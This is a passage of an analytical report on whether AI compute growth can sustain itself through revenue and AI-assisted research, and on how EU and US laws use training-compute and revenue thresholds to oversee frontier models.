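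Oracle plans to power a site in New Mexico with its own fuel cells but is still applying for an air permit. In Wisconsin, it is working with the electricity regulator on a grid connection. Its managers say neither site will affect this year's forecasts. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

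## Can the loop keep itself going? Three economic models

Companies have paid for most of the recent growth in AI computing power with profits from older businesses and with investors' money. For the compute feedback loop to keep itself going, each increase in compute must bring in enough extra revenue to buy the next one. That depends above all on the elasticity of revenue to compute, which measures how strongly sales respond to extra compute. Nobody has measured this elasticity well, and small differences in it have large effects.

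### A small model of the loop

A simple model, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows why. Let C be the compute used to train a developer's model and A the level of algorithmic progress. Researchers call the product AC effective compute, because a training method that is twice as efficient is worth as much as twice the compute. Suppose the developer's revenue is proportional to

(AC)^b

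where b is the elasticity. At b = 0.5, for example, four times the compute brings in twice the revenue. The developer spends a fixed share of each year's revenue on the next year's compute. The compute it can buy with a dollar grows by a factor h each year, and A grows by a factor a. If compute grew by a factor g this year, revenue grew by (ag)^b, so next year's compute will grow by

h(ag)^b

Growth settles down when this expression equals g. Taking logarithms and solving for g gives

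ln g = (ln h + b ln a) / (1 − b)

as long as b is below 1. Suppose h is 1.4, an assumed value close to the recent improvement in chip performance per dollar, and a is 3, the rate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also use. With b = 0.5, compute then grows about 5.9-fold a year and revenue 4.2-fold. Training compute for frontier models has in fact grown about fivefold a year, but that is no evidence that b is 0.5, because outside money paid for much of it.

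The table starts from a year in which compute tripled and follows the model for three more years.

| Elasticity b | Growth after one year | After two years | After three years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.2-fold | 5.0-fold | 5.4-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 0.8 | 8.1-fold | 18-fold | 34-fold | 436-fold |
| 1 | 13-fold | 53-fold | 222-fold | never |

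When b is 1 or more, every 1% of extra compute earns enough to buy at least another 1%, and better chips and methods add to that, so growth keeps accelerating. Nobody could build chips and power stations fast enough to reach the larger figures, so at a high elasticity, money would no longer be what limits the developer.

When the elasticity of revenue to compute, b, is low, outside money has to cover the gap between revenue and spending on compute. To keep compute growing fivefold a year with b = 0.25, the developer's spending per dollar of revenue would have to rise by about 80% each year. If revenue responded to compute as weakly as the productivity of Merali's translators did, b would be about 0.065, and spending per dollar of revenue would have to triple each year. Investors might accept that for a few years, but not for a decade.

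### Investing before the revenue arrives

In the small model, a developer spends only what it earned the year before, but real investors pay for data centres because of what they expect AI to do later. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulator of the world economy, replaces the small model's fixed share of earnings with an investment decision based on expectations about the future.

In GATE, investment buys chips, chip factories and data centres, and pays for research into better hardware and software. Together these determine the stock of effective compute, which is split between training AI and running it. More training compute increases the share of work tasks that AI can do. More compute for running AI increases the number of "digital workers" available for those tasks. Automation raises economic output, some of which goes back into AI. At every date, the simulator sets consumption, investment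 in AI and investment in other capital to maximize the present value of all future consumption.

Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion, earns nothing for three years and then earns $30 billion a year for ten years. A developer that could spend only current revenue might never build it. But at an interest rate of 8%, the future income is worth about $160 billion today, so a far-sighted investor would go ahead. If the investor thought there was only an even chance that the AI would work, the expected value would fall to $80 billion, and the project would no longer look worth its cost. An optional part of *GATE* models this kind of uncertainty by letting investors' beliefs change as they see how much work AI can do. Uncertainty usually slows investment and automation.

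GATE's main result is that expected automation can drive investment, which can then bring that automation about. Economic growth accelerates in some scenarios. The process can slow because expanding production quickly is costly, chips can become only so efficient, energy is limited, and some tasks may remain hard to automate. Users set the strength of each constraint, so GATE produces a range of scenarios rather than a single forecast.

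GATE also has no competing companies. A single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to benefit a typical consumer. This planner counts everything society gains from AI, whereas a developer counts only what customers pay it. When rivals copied OpenAI's reasoning models and prices fell, customers gained a lot that OpenAI could not spend on chips. Users can imitate this problem by making the planner undervalue research. But companies can also invest more than a planner would, because part of the reward for a better model is taking a rival's customers, which doesn't benefit society as a whole. GATE could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much companies will spend.

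Epoch AI acknowledges other limits. GATE leaves out the supply of data, treats algorithmic progress as a single number and assumes a fixed list of tasks, although new kinds of work may appear as old ones disappear. It also treats consumer demand simply, which matters for the revenue loop because how much people will pay for more AI determines b.

### Ten times the revenue for 15 points

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has used actual sales to estimate the link between capability and revenue. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compares the leading developer's annualised revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or 17% per point.

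They wanted this link for a forecast of when AI will take over programming. Their milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They project revenue forward and guess how much a company would be earning when it reached the milestone. They also made forecasts from the speed-up that programmers report and from METR's time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. In August, the authors' own median forecasts ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. All three methods rely on the same projection of effective compute, so their agreement supports the dates less than it would if the methods were independent.

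The link between revenue and the ECI also gives a rough estimate of b. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time the natural logarithm of training compute rises by one. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 15 points. If 15 points also bring ten times the revenue, then ten times the compute brings ten times the revenue, and b is about 1, the value at which growth in the small model never settles.

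Neither group draws that conclusion, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The AI Futures Project says its curve leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as a developer using more of its compute to serve customers or earning a larger margin on each sale. It also doubts that revenue will keep rising exponentially with the ECI. It therefore assumes that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year rather than tenfold. It also assumes that the ECI is rising 15 points a year, and together these assumptions imply that b is between about 0.7 and 0.84. Even if b is 0.7, compute in the small model would eventually grow 40-fold a year.

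### The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

The leading developer can increase its revenue by taking customers from a rival, so the combined revenue of the two largest developers is a better measure. Epoch AI gives their combined run rate.

| | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous row, as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
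| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, revenue grew about fivefold for every 15-point rise in 2025, and nearly ninefold for every 15-point rise in the first part of 2026. If the ECI alone determined revenue, the two figures would have been the same. Customers may have responded especially strongly to coding agents, which became much more useful at the end of 2025, or something other than capability may have increased sales.

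The tenfold link then failed in the autumn. The best ECI score rose by about five points between August and September, which should have roughly doubled revenue. But by the end of October the two companies' combined run rate was about $131 billion, only 25% higher than in August. Anthropic's run rate, the larger of the two, also rose by 25%. A forecast based on the link would have been too high by tens of billions of dollars. Customers may need more than a few weeks to make use of a better model, so the missing revenue could still come later.

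OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud platforms differently, which distorts the series. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the value of these sales as revenue, while Anthropic counts all of it. If a customer had moved $1 billion of these purchases from OpenAI to Anthropic during that period, OpenAI's revenue would have fallen by $0.2 billion and Anthropic's would have risen by $1 billion. Their combined revenue would have appeared to grow by $0.8 billion even though the customer spent no more.

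This effect is probably too small to explain the growth in 2026. If 30% of Anthropic's sales went through cloud platforms, counting them as OpenAI did would reduce August's total from $105 billion to about $89 billion, and the total at the start of the year from $30 billion to about $28 billion. Combined revenue would still have grown 3.2-fold in under eight months, compared with 3.5-fold in the published series. The distortion would be larger if the share of Anthropic's sales going through cloud platforms had risen. Epoch AI also warns that the dates and amounts behind the series are uncertain.

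### Progress or diffusion

Even perfectly consistent accounts would not be enough to estimate b, because revenue also grows through diffusion, as more customers adopt the technology. Epoch AI asks how much of the growth comes from progress in AI and how much from diffusion, which slows down once most potential customers have adopted the technology.

The small model can include diffusion as a factor that multiplies revenue each year, regardless of how capability changes. The table compares two developers that would look almost identical today.

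| | Growth from progress alone | Growth from progress and diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity b | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Yearly growth in revenue due to diffusion | none | twofold |
| Compute growth now | 5.9-fold | 5.7-fold |
| Revenue growth now | 4.2-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Compute growth once diffusion ends | 5.9-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Revenue growth once diffusion ends | 4.2-fold | 1.6-fold |

A lender could not tell from several years of sales which developer could repay a loan based on fourfold growth. The estimates of b from the ECI have the same problem, because they count all the growth that happened while scores were rising as an effect of capability. If diffusion accounted for half of that growth, measured in doublings, an estimate of 1 would fall to 0.5.

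Epoch AI points out that progress and diffusion may be hard to separate even in principle, because each big improvement could create a new product with its own wave of adoption. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have started another wave at the end of 2025. If more waves follow, perhaps when AI can handle large projects or office work outside programming, revenue will depend on progress. If coding agents were the last big new product for some time, revenue growth will fade even while benchmark scores keep rising.

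Revenue can't keep growing at its past rate for very long. If it triples every year, today's $100 billion will grow about 1,000-fold in a little over six years, to roughly the size of the world economy. Epoch AI therefore argues that within about six years, either growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy.

An experiment could separate the two effects. Suppose a developer kept a random 5% of its customers on the old model for three months after releasing a new one, with prices unchanged. If spending rose by 20% among customers on the old model and by 50% among those on the new one, the 20% would be due to ordinary diffusion, and the new model would have raised spending by a further 25%. If the new model scored four ECI points higher, b would be about 0.36. The result would still exaggerate the industry-wide effect, since some of the customers kept on the old model would switch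 to a rival.

Without such an experiment, developers could publish monthly spending by each year's new customers, broken down by model and type of task. Researchers could then check whether sales of an unchanged model keep growing and whether customers use a better model for new kinds of work. Figures on unmet demand would also help, because new capacity can raise sales even if models don't improve. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers need to know how capability affects developers' cost of raising money.

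### AI that speeds up AI research

The small model assumes that algorithms improve threefold every year, however capable the AI becomes. But AI now helps write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results behind the next AI model. This creates another loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI further, even if the developer never sells anything.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this research loop would have to be to sustain an acceleration by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or the amount of compute. Progress usually gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so a little help from AI isn't enough. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

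- the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort rises by 1%;
- the increase in research effort that comes from one more ECI point;
- the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency improves.

If the product is more than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If it is less than 1, the extra gains shrink from round to round.

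They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last quantity, assuming that better algorithms raise the ECI as much as an equal increase in compute does. The research loop therefore sustains itself if each ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Staff at Anthropic reported in an April 2026 survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, while the benefit in early 2025 was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They conclude that the research loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

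This is a rough calculation, as they admit. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the survey was about yet another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers' work is also only one input to research, which needs a lot of compute for experiments too. Both facts suggest the true figure was below 9%. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

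METR published newer evidence on 5 November 2026, after its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the ECI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports.

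In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

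But a large speed-up does not by itself show that the research loop has become self-sustaining. Suppose that every 1% of improvement leads, through faster research, to a further k%. That second improvement leads to another k² per cent, and so on. When k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% per point gives a k of 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. Progress would then eventually settle at 2.4 times the speed it would have had without AI's help. A 1.7-fold speed-up requires a k of only 0.41. METR's results are therefore compatible with a research loop well below the threshold, but also with one above it if most of the effect is still to come.

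*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a closely related threshold and reaches the same conclusion by a different route, finding that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loop to sustain itself. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary acceleration. How soon anyone could notice the difference depends on the delay between an improvement and its effect on research.

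In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If productivity rises 15% with each ECI point, it doubles in about five points. So if the polls were accurate and the new model was less than five points better than Mythos 5, the loop would have passed the threshold. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

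Outsiders can't check most of METR's other evidence either. Anthropic removed much of it from the published report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that revealing what caused the speed-up would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access, which makes some critics doubt its independence. METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold, and it warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues is not a fully independent check, since Cunningham works at METR, which helped to fund the paper.

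### Faster research without more revenue

METR measured progress on well-defined tasks whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve quickly at such tasks, including many in AI research, but much more slowly at the work that most customers would pay for. An AI might find faster ways to train models without being any better at advising a hospital or negotiating a contract, in which case research would accelerate without faster revenue growth.

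Data from inside other companies suggest this gap is real. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares popular forecasts with OpenAI and Google figures on how their staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI could reliably complete were much shorter in real research than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his analysis does not refute METR's finding. Both could be right if benchmark scores are improving much faster than performance on messier work.

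An acceleration in research could also be short. Suppose training a model involves two steps, each costing $50 million, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total cost from $100 million to $55 million. Making it another ten times as efficient saves only $4.5 million more, and no further progress on it can bring the total below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It ends unless AI also starts helping researchers improve the other step.

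METR saw no convincing sign of such a bottleneck in the coming year, although Infobae notes that METR's researchers changed their minds about bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. Most of the faster models were also unreleased. They could speed up Anthropic's research immediately, but they could not bring in revenue until customers could use them.

### Putting the two loops together

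Cunningham and colleagues left revenue out of their calculation, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect economic effects to take longer. Their conclusion that feedback is too weak therefore applies to the research loop alone. They do give a more general condition, in which revenue buys compute for training and for research. If the supply of data is ignored, and if compute makes up two-thirds of research costs, it simplifies to

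k + b + (2/3)b > 1

Here k is the strength of the research loop, b is the effect of buying more training compute, and (2/3)b is the effect of buying more research compute. The two-thirds comes from an older estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

| | Research loop k | Elasticity b needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
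| Staff survey taken at face value | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| AI speeds up only the third of research done by people | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| No research loop | 0 | 0.60 |

With revenue included, the threshold is much easier to reach. The elasticities of 0.7 to 1 implied by the ECI would exceed it in every row, even if AI gave no help with research. An elasticity as low as the response of Merali's translators would fall short in every row. If diffusion accounts for half of past growth, the estimate is 0.5, which would exceed the threshold in the first two rows, though only barely in the second. Whether the loop can keep itself going therefore depends mostly on how much of the growth in revenue came from better models, which cannot be determined from the available data.

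The general condition also assumes that a company that earns 1% more adds 1% more compute without pushing up the price of chips. This assumption favours acceleration. It might hold for a small developer, but the largest developers' orders help to push prices up, which weakens the revenue loop without affecting how useful AI is in research.

The two loops also run at very different speeds. A developer can use a better model in its own research within days of finishing it. To get more compute from the same model, the developer has to release it, wait for customers to adopt it, raise money and then build data centres, the largest of which take about two years to build. An acceleration that began in 2026 would therefore come mainly from research at first, and most of the data centres funded by the resulting revenue would open in 2028 or later.

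## Laws that use training compute as a threshold

Governments move more slowly than AI developers. Legislatures take years to pass complicated laws, public bodies get new budgets once a year, and neither gains staff when AI companies earn more. Many critics therefore expect the compute feedback loop to leave public oversight further behind each year. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 20 interviews and found that AI has made the gap between policymaking and technology one of the widest ever.

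Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written rules for models whose training compute exceeds a fixed threshold. Developers can easily calculate their training compute, but the right threshold changes as training runs grow and methods improve.

### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The table compares the Act's progress with the training compute of frontier models, assuming that compute grew fivefold each year.

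| | Step | Training compute compared with April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms | 70 times |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 200 times |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 1,000 times |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5,000 times |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 42,000 times |
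| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 120,000 times |

The last two rows assume that the trend continues. Even the figure for August 2026 is uncertain, because Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold growth a year, which works out to between 1,500 and 13,000 times.

The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed both. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities.

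This delay supports the critics less than it seems to, because a program that ranks job applicants can discriminate whether it runs on a large model or a small one. The growth of training runs therefore has little effect on how urgent those duties are. The rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to the loop. They were not in the 2021 proposal, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Two years and eight months passed between the political agreement and enforcement, long enough for training compute to grow about 70-fold.

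Politicians can also change AI rules quickly when they want to. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law eight months later. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) reports that the bans took effect on 2 December 2026. In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI executive order on his first day in office.

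Oversight is therefore slow partly by choice. Uuk reports that the Commission has yet to decide whether to regulate AI more heavily, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries do not follow. The loop may influence that choice, since a government has more to lose from driving AI companies away when they are investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

### How a compute threshold works

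A developer can calculate training compute before anyone has tested the model, and even before training starts. One method that the EU accepts multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak number of operations a chip can do each second, and U is the fraction of that peak it achieves. *Thomson* (2026) applies this formula to a model that took about 88,000 chip hours to train. At peak speed, the chips would have done 7.1 × 10^23 operations. They averaged about 65% of that speed, which gives 4.6 × 10^23. Both figures are far below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the Act's stricter rules don't apply to the model.

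Compute also separates large developers from small ones. A university with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of those chips, and using all of it could have reached 10^26 in less than two days. A compute threshold therefore lets a legislature exempt most universities and start-ups without testing their models.

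*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as an initial filter for this reason. A regulator can use it to decide which models to examine, but tests are then needed to establish how dangerous each model is.

The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the copy of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

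The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and under its guidance the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* argues that the Act suits a fast-changing technology because it assesses these models by their capabilities and potential impact instead of listing particular technologies.

American lawmakers chose a higher number.

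| | Training compute | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | none | enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | none | revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million a year, for the strictest duties | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million a year | takes effect in January 2027 |

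President Biden's order, signed in October 2023, required developers to report large training runs to the government, with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Its threshold includes compute used for later stages, such as reinforcement learning, as well as the original training run. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July members of Congress were proposing to require developers of frontier models to build in an emergency shutdown.

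### More models above the line

Suppose that a threshold T is higher than the compute M used for the largest existing model, and that the largest training run grows by a factor g each year. The largest model reaches the threshold after

t = ln(T/M) / ln g

years. At fivefold growth, a threshold ten times higher than today's largest model lasts 1.4 years. To last ten years, it would have to be almost ten million times higher, and it would cover no models at all until then.

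Biden's threshold was about five times the compute of GPT-4, then among the largest models known. The formula predicts that a model would cross it in about a year. xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have crossed it, came out in February 2025, almost 16 months after the order and the month after Trump revoked it. Developers also had to report planned training runs, so the order could still have given officials useful information.

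A law with a compute threshold starts to apply when a model crosses the threshold, so the crossing does not make the law outdated. GPT-4 was already above the EU's threshold when negotiators agreed on it. The difficulty comes later, when ordinary models cross the threshold too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP.

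| | Notable models above 10^26 |
|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | about 10 |
| Start of 2027 | about 30 |
| 2028 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 235 |

The projection for 2030 falls to 61 models if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms and spreads to more developers. Epoch AI counts all versions built from one training run as a single model, so a regulator that counted each version separately would have more models to oversee. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

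Public counts cannot yet confirm the projection. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's separate estimate for Grok 4 brings the total to three. That is well short of the ten it projected for the start of 2026, but developers had another half a year to release more.

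Models above a threshold have become harder to count because developers publish less about training than they used to. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since then, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 by December 2026. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores, and those estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. To know which models are above its threshold, a regulator needs the legal power to request compute figures from developers.

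The number of models above the threshold also grows because compute gets cheaper. Performing 10^26 operations on H100 chips would cost about $140 million if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed and cost $2 an hour each, the price DeepSeek assumed. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.5-fold a year, the same computation will cost about $42 million after three years and $18 million after five. By then, a threshold intended for a handful of rich companies would cover many medium-sized ones.

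### More capability below the line

Algorithmic progress creates the opposite problem. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, after two years it is a ninth of what it was. The table starts with a capability that takes 5 × 10^25 operations today. It uses Epoch AI's range of estimates for algorithmic progress, with threefold a year in between.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Compute needed after two years | Compared with the EU's threshold |
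|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.5 × 10^25 | above |
| 3-fold | 5.6 × 10^24 | below |
| 5.3-fold | 1.8 × 10^24 | below |

At least one model trained with less compute than the EU's threshold has matched a model trained with more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Five months later DeepSeek released V3, which performed at least as well. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, so by the usual approximation its training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a third of the threshold. Some of the difference reflects Meta's choices, but a regulator relying on compute alone would still have examined Llama 3.1 405B and ignored V3.

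Training compute also excludes inference compute, so a reasoning model can solve harder problems by working on them longer without getting closer to the threshold.

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models covered, but it would also exempt more capable ones. Suppose the EU raised its threshold 25-fold over two years to match the growth of the largest training runs. If algorithmic progress tripled effective compute each year, a model just below the new threshold would have 225 times the effective compute of a model just below the old one at the start of the period. Lowering the threshold would account for better methods but cover many more models.

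Lawmakers therefore have to decide which kind of danger the threshold is meant to address. Unfamiliar dangers will probably appear first in the most capable models, and a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would keep covering those. In Epoch AI's main scenario, about 11 new models a year would meet that threshold by 2030, a number one office could plausibly examine. But a known danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, does not go away when better models come out. A threshold could address it only by falling as training methods improve, and direct tests for the dangerous ability would be more reliable.

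The EU can change its threshold without passing another law, because the Act lets the Commission amend it by a delegated act. Parliament or the member states' governments normally have three months to block the amendment, which can be extended by another three. The European Commission (2025) published a set of expert reports that included one on compute thresholds. A year later, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still gives 10^25 as the EU's figure. In California, by contrast, the legislature has to make any change to SB 53's definitions, though from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them.

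### Revenue tests

The strictest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act based on how much a developer had spent on compute, but the state later amended it to use revenue, as California does. Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test.

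These revenue tests suit the compute feedback loop because they apply to the companies that the loop enriches. They also spare a small company that can now afford 10^26 operations. But a company can build a capable model long before it earns much revenue. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was $386 million, below SB 53's $500 million threshold, so the law's strictest duties would not have applied to Anthropic in 2025 if the law had been in force then. Epoch AI's rough estimate for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The duties would have applied in 2026, because Anthropic's 2025 revenue was well above $500 million.

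Developers that give their models away can stay below the revenue threshold for longer. Z.ai's annualized revenue was $74 million in January 2026, so its 2025 revenue was probably well under $500 million. Yet by October 2026 its best model was only about half a year behind the best closed models at cybersecurity tasks. Z.ai's sales grew so fast in 2026 that it will probably cross the threshold in 2027. A laboratory that raised billions from investors and sold nothing could stay below the threshold indefinitely, though New York's original test, which was based on spending, would have covered it.

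Revenue also matters for penalties. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Three per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, and the maximum rises as a company's revenue grows. California's maximum is $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine is unlikely to deter it, though bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

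### What public evaluators can spend

The EU AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares. Soares explains that the Commission had proposed 38 more posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although Fortune (2026) reports that the EU was expanding the office by that number. The new posts would increase the staff by 26%. Meanwhile, OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

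Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no power to regulate them. The November 2026 Budget included £120 million (roughly $160 million) for it as part of a larger AI package, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Even if the institute spends all of this in one year, that is little more than OpenAI plans to spend on compute per day in 2026. Congress gave the institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million in 2024, about as much as OpenAI spent on research and development every 11 hours that year.

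OpenAI spends its compute budget on serving customers and training models, which evaluators don't have to do, so these comparisons do not show that the evaluators have too little money. Aviation regulators, for example, certify aircraft but spend less than the companies that build them. A law can also require developers to pay for tests or provide the computing power to run them.

The comparisons show that a public evaluator could not repeat a developer's largest experiments to check the results. It may also struggle to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they would examine. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on a Politico report, describes recruitment difficulties in the AI Office's safety unit, which had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025.

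The number of models per evaluator is a more useful measure. In mid-2025 Epoch AI knew of 33 models above the EU's threshold, slightly fewer than one for each of the 38 people now in the safety team. If the team doubled to 76 and there were 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028, as forecast, each person would have between 1.4 and four. Some of those models will be obsolete, and one inspection of a company may cover several. Still, doubling the team once would not keep up with the number of models.

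The AI Office can reduce its workload by concentrating on a few companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should focus on the small number of developers with the most capable models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the office gained the power to enforce the rules.

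Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates that first use to 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Sending questions takes much less work than testing a model, so these inquiries show little about whether the office could evaluate several frontier models at once.

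Governments could also tie funding for oversight to AI companies' revenue. The EU's Digital Services Act charges very large online platforms and search engines for their own supervision, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT under that law. But the law caps the fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss, as OpenAI does, pays nothing. A fee of 0.05% of revenue would have raised about $6.5 million from OpenAI in 2025, and the amount would grow with sales. Experienced evaluators would still take time to train, but regulators would no longer have to wait for a yearly budget to keep pace with the industry.

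### Few companies and visible sites

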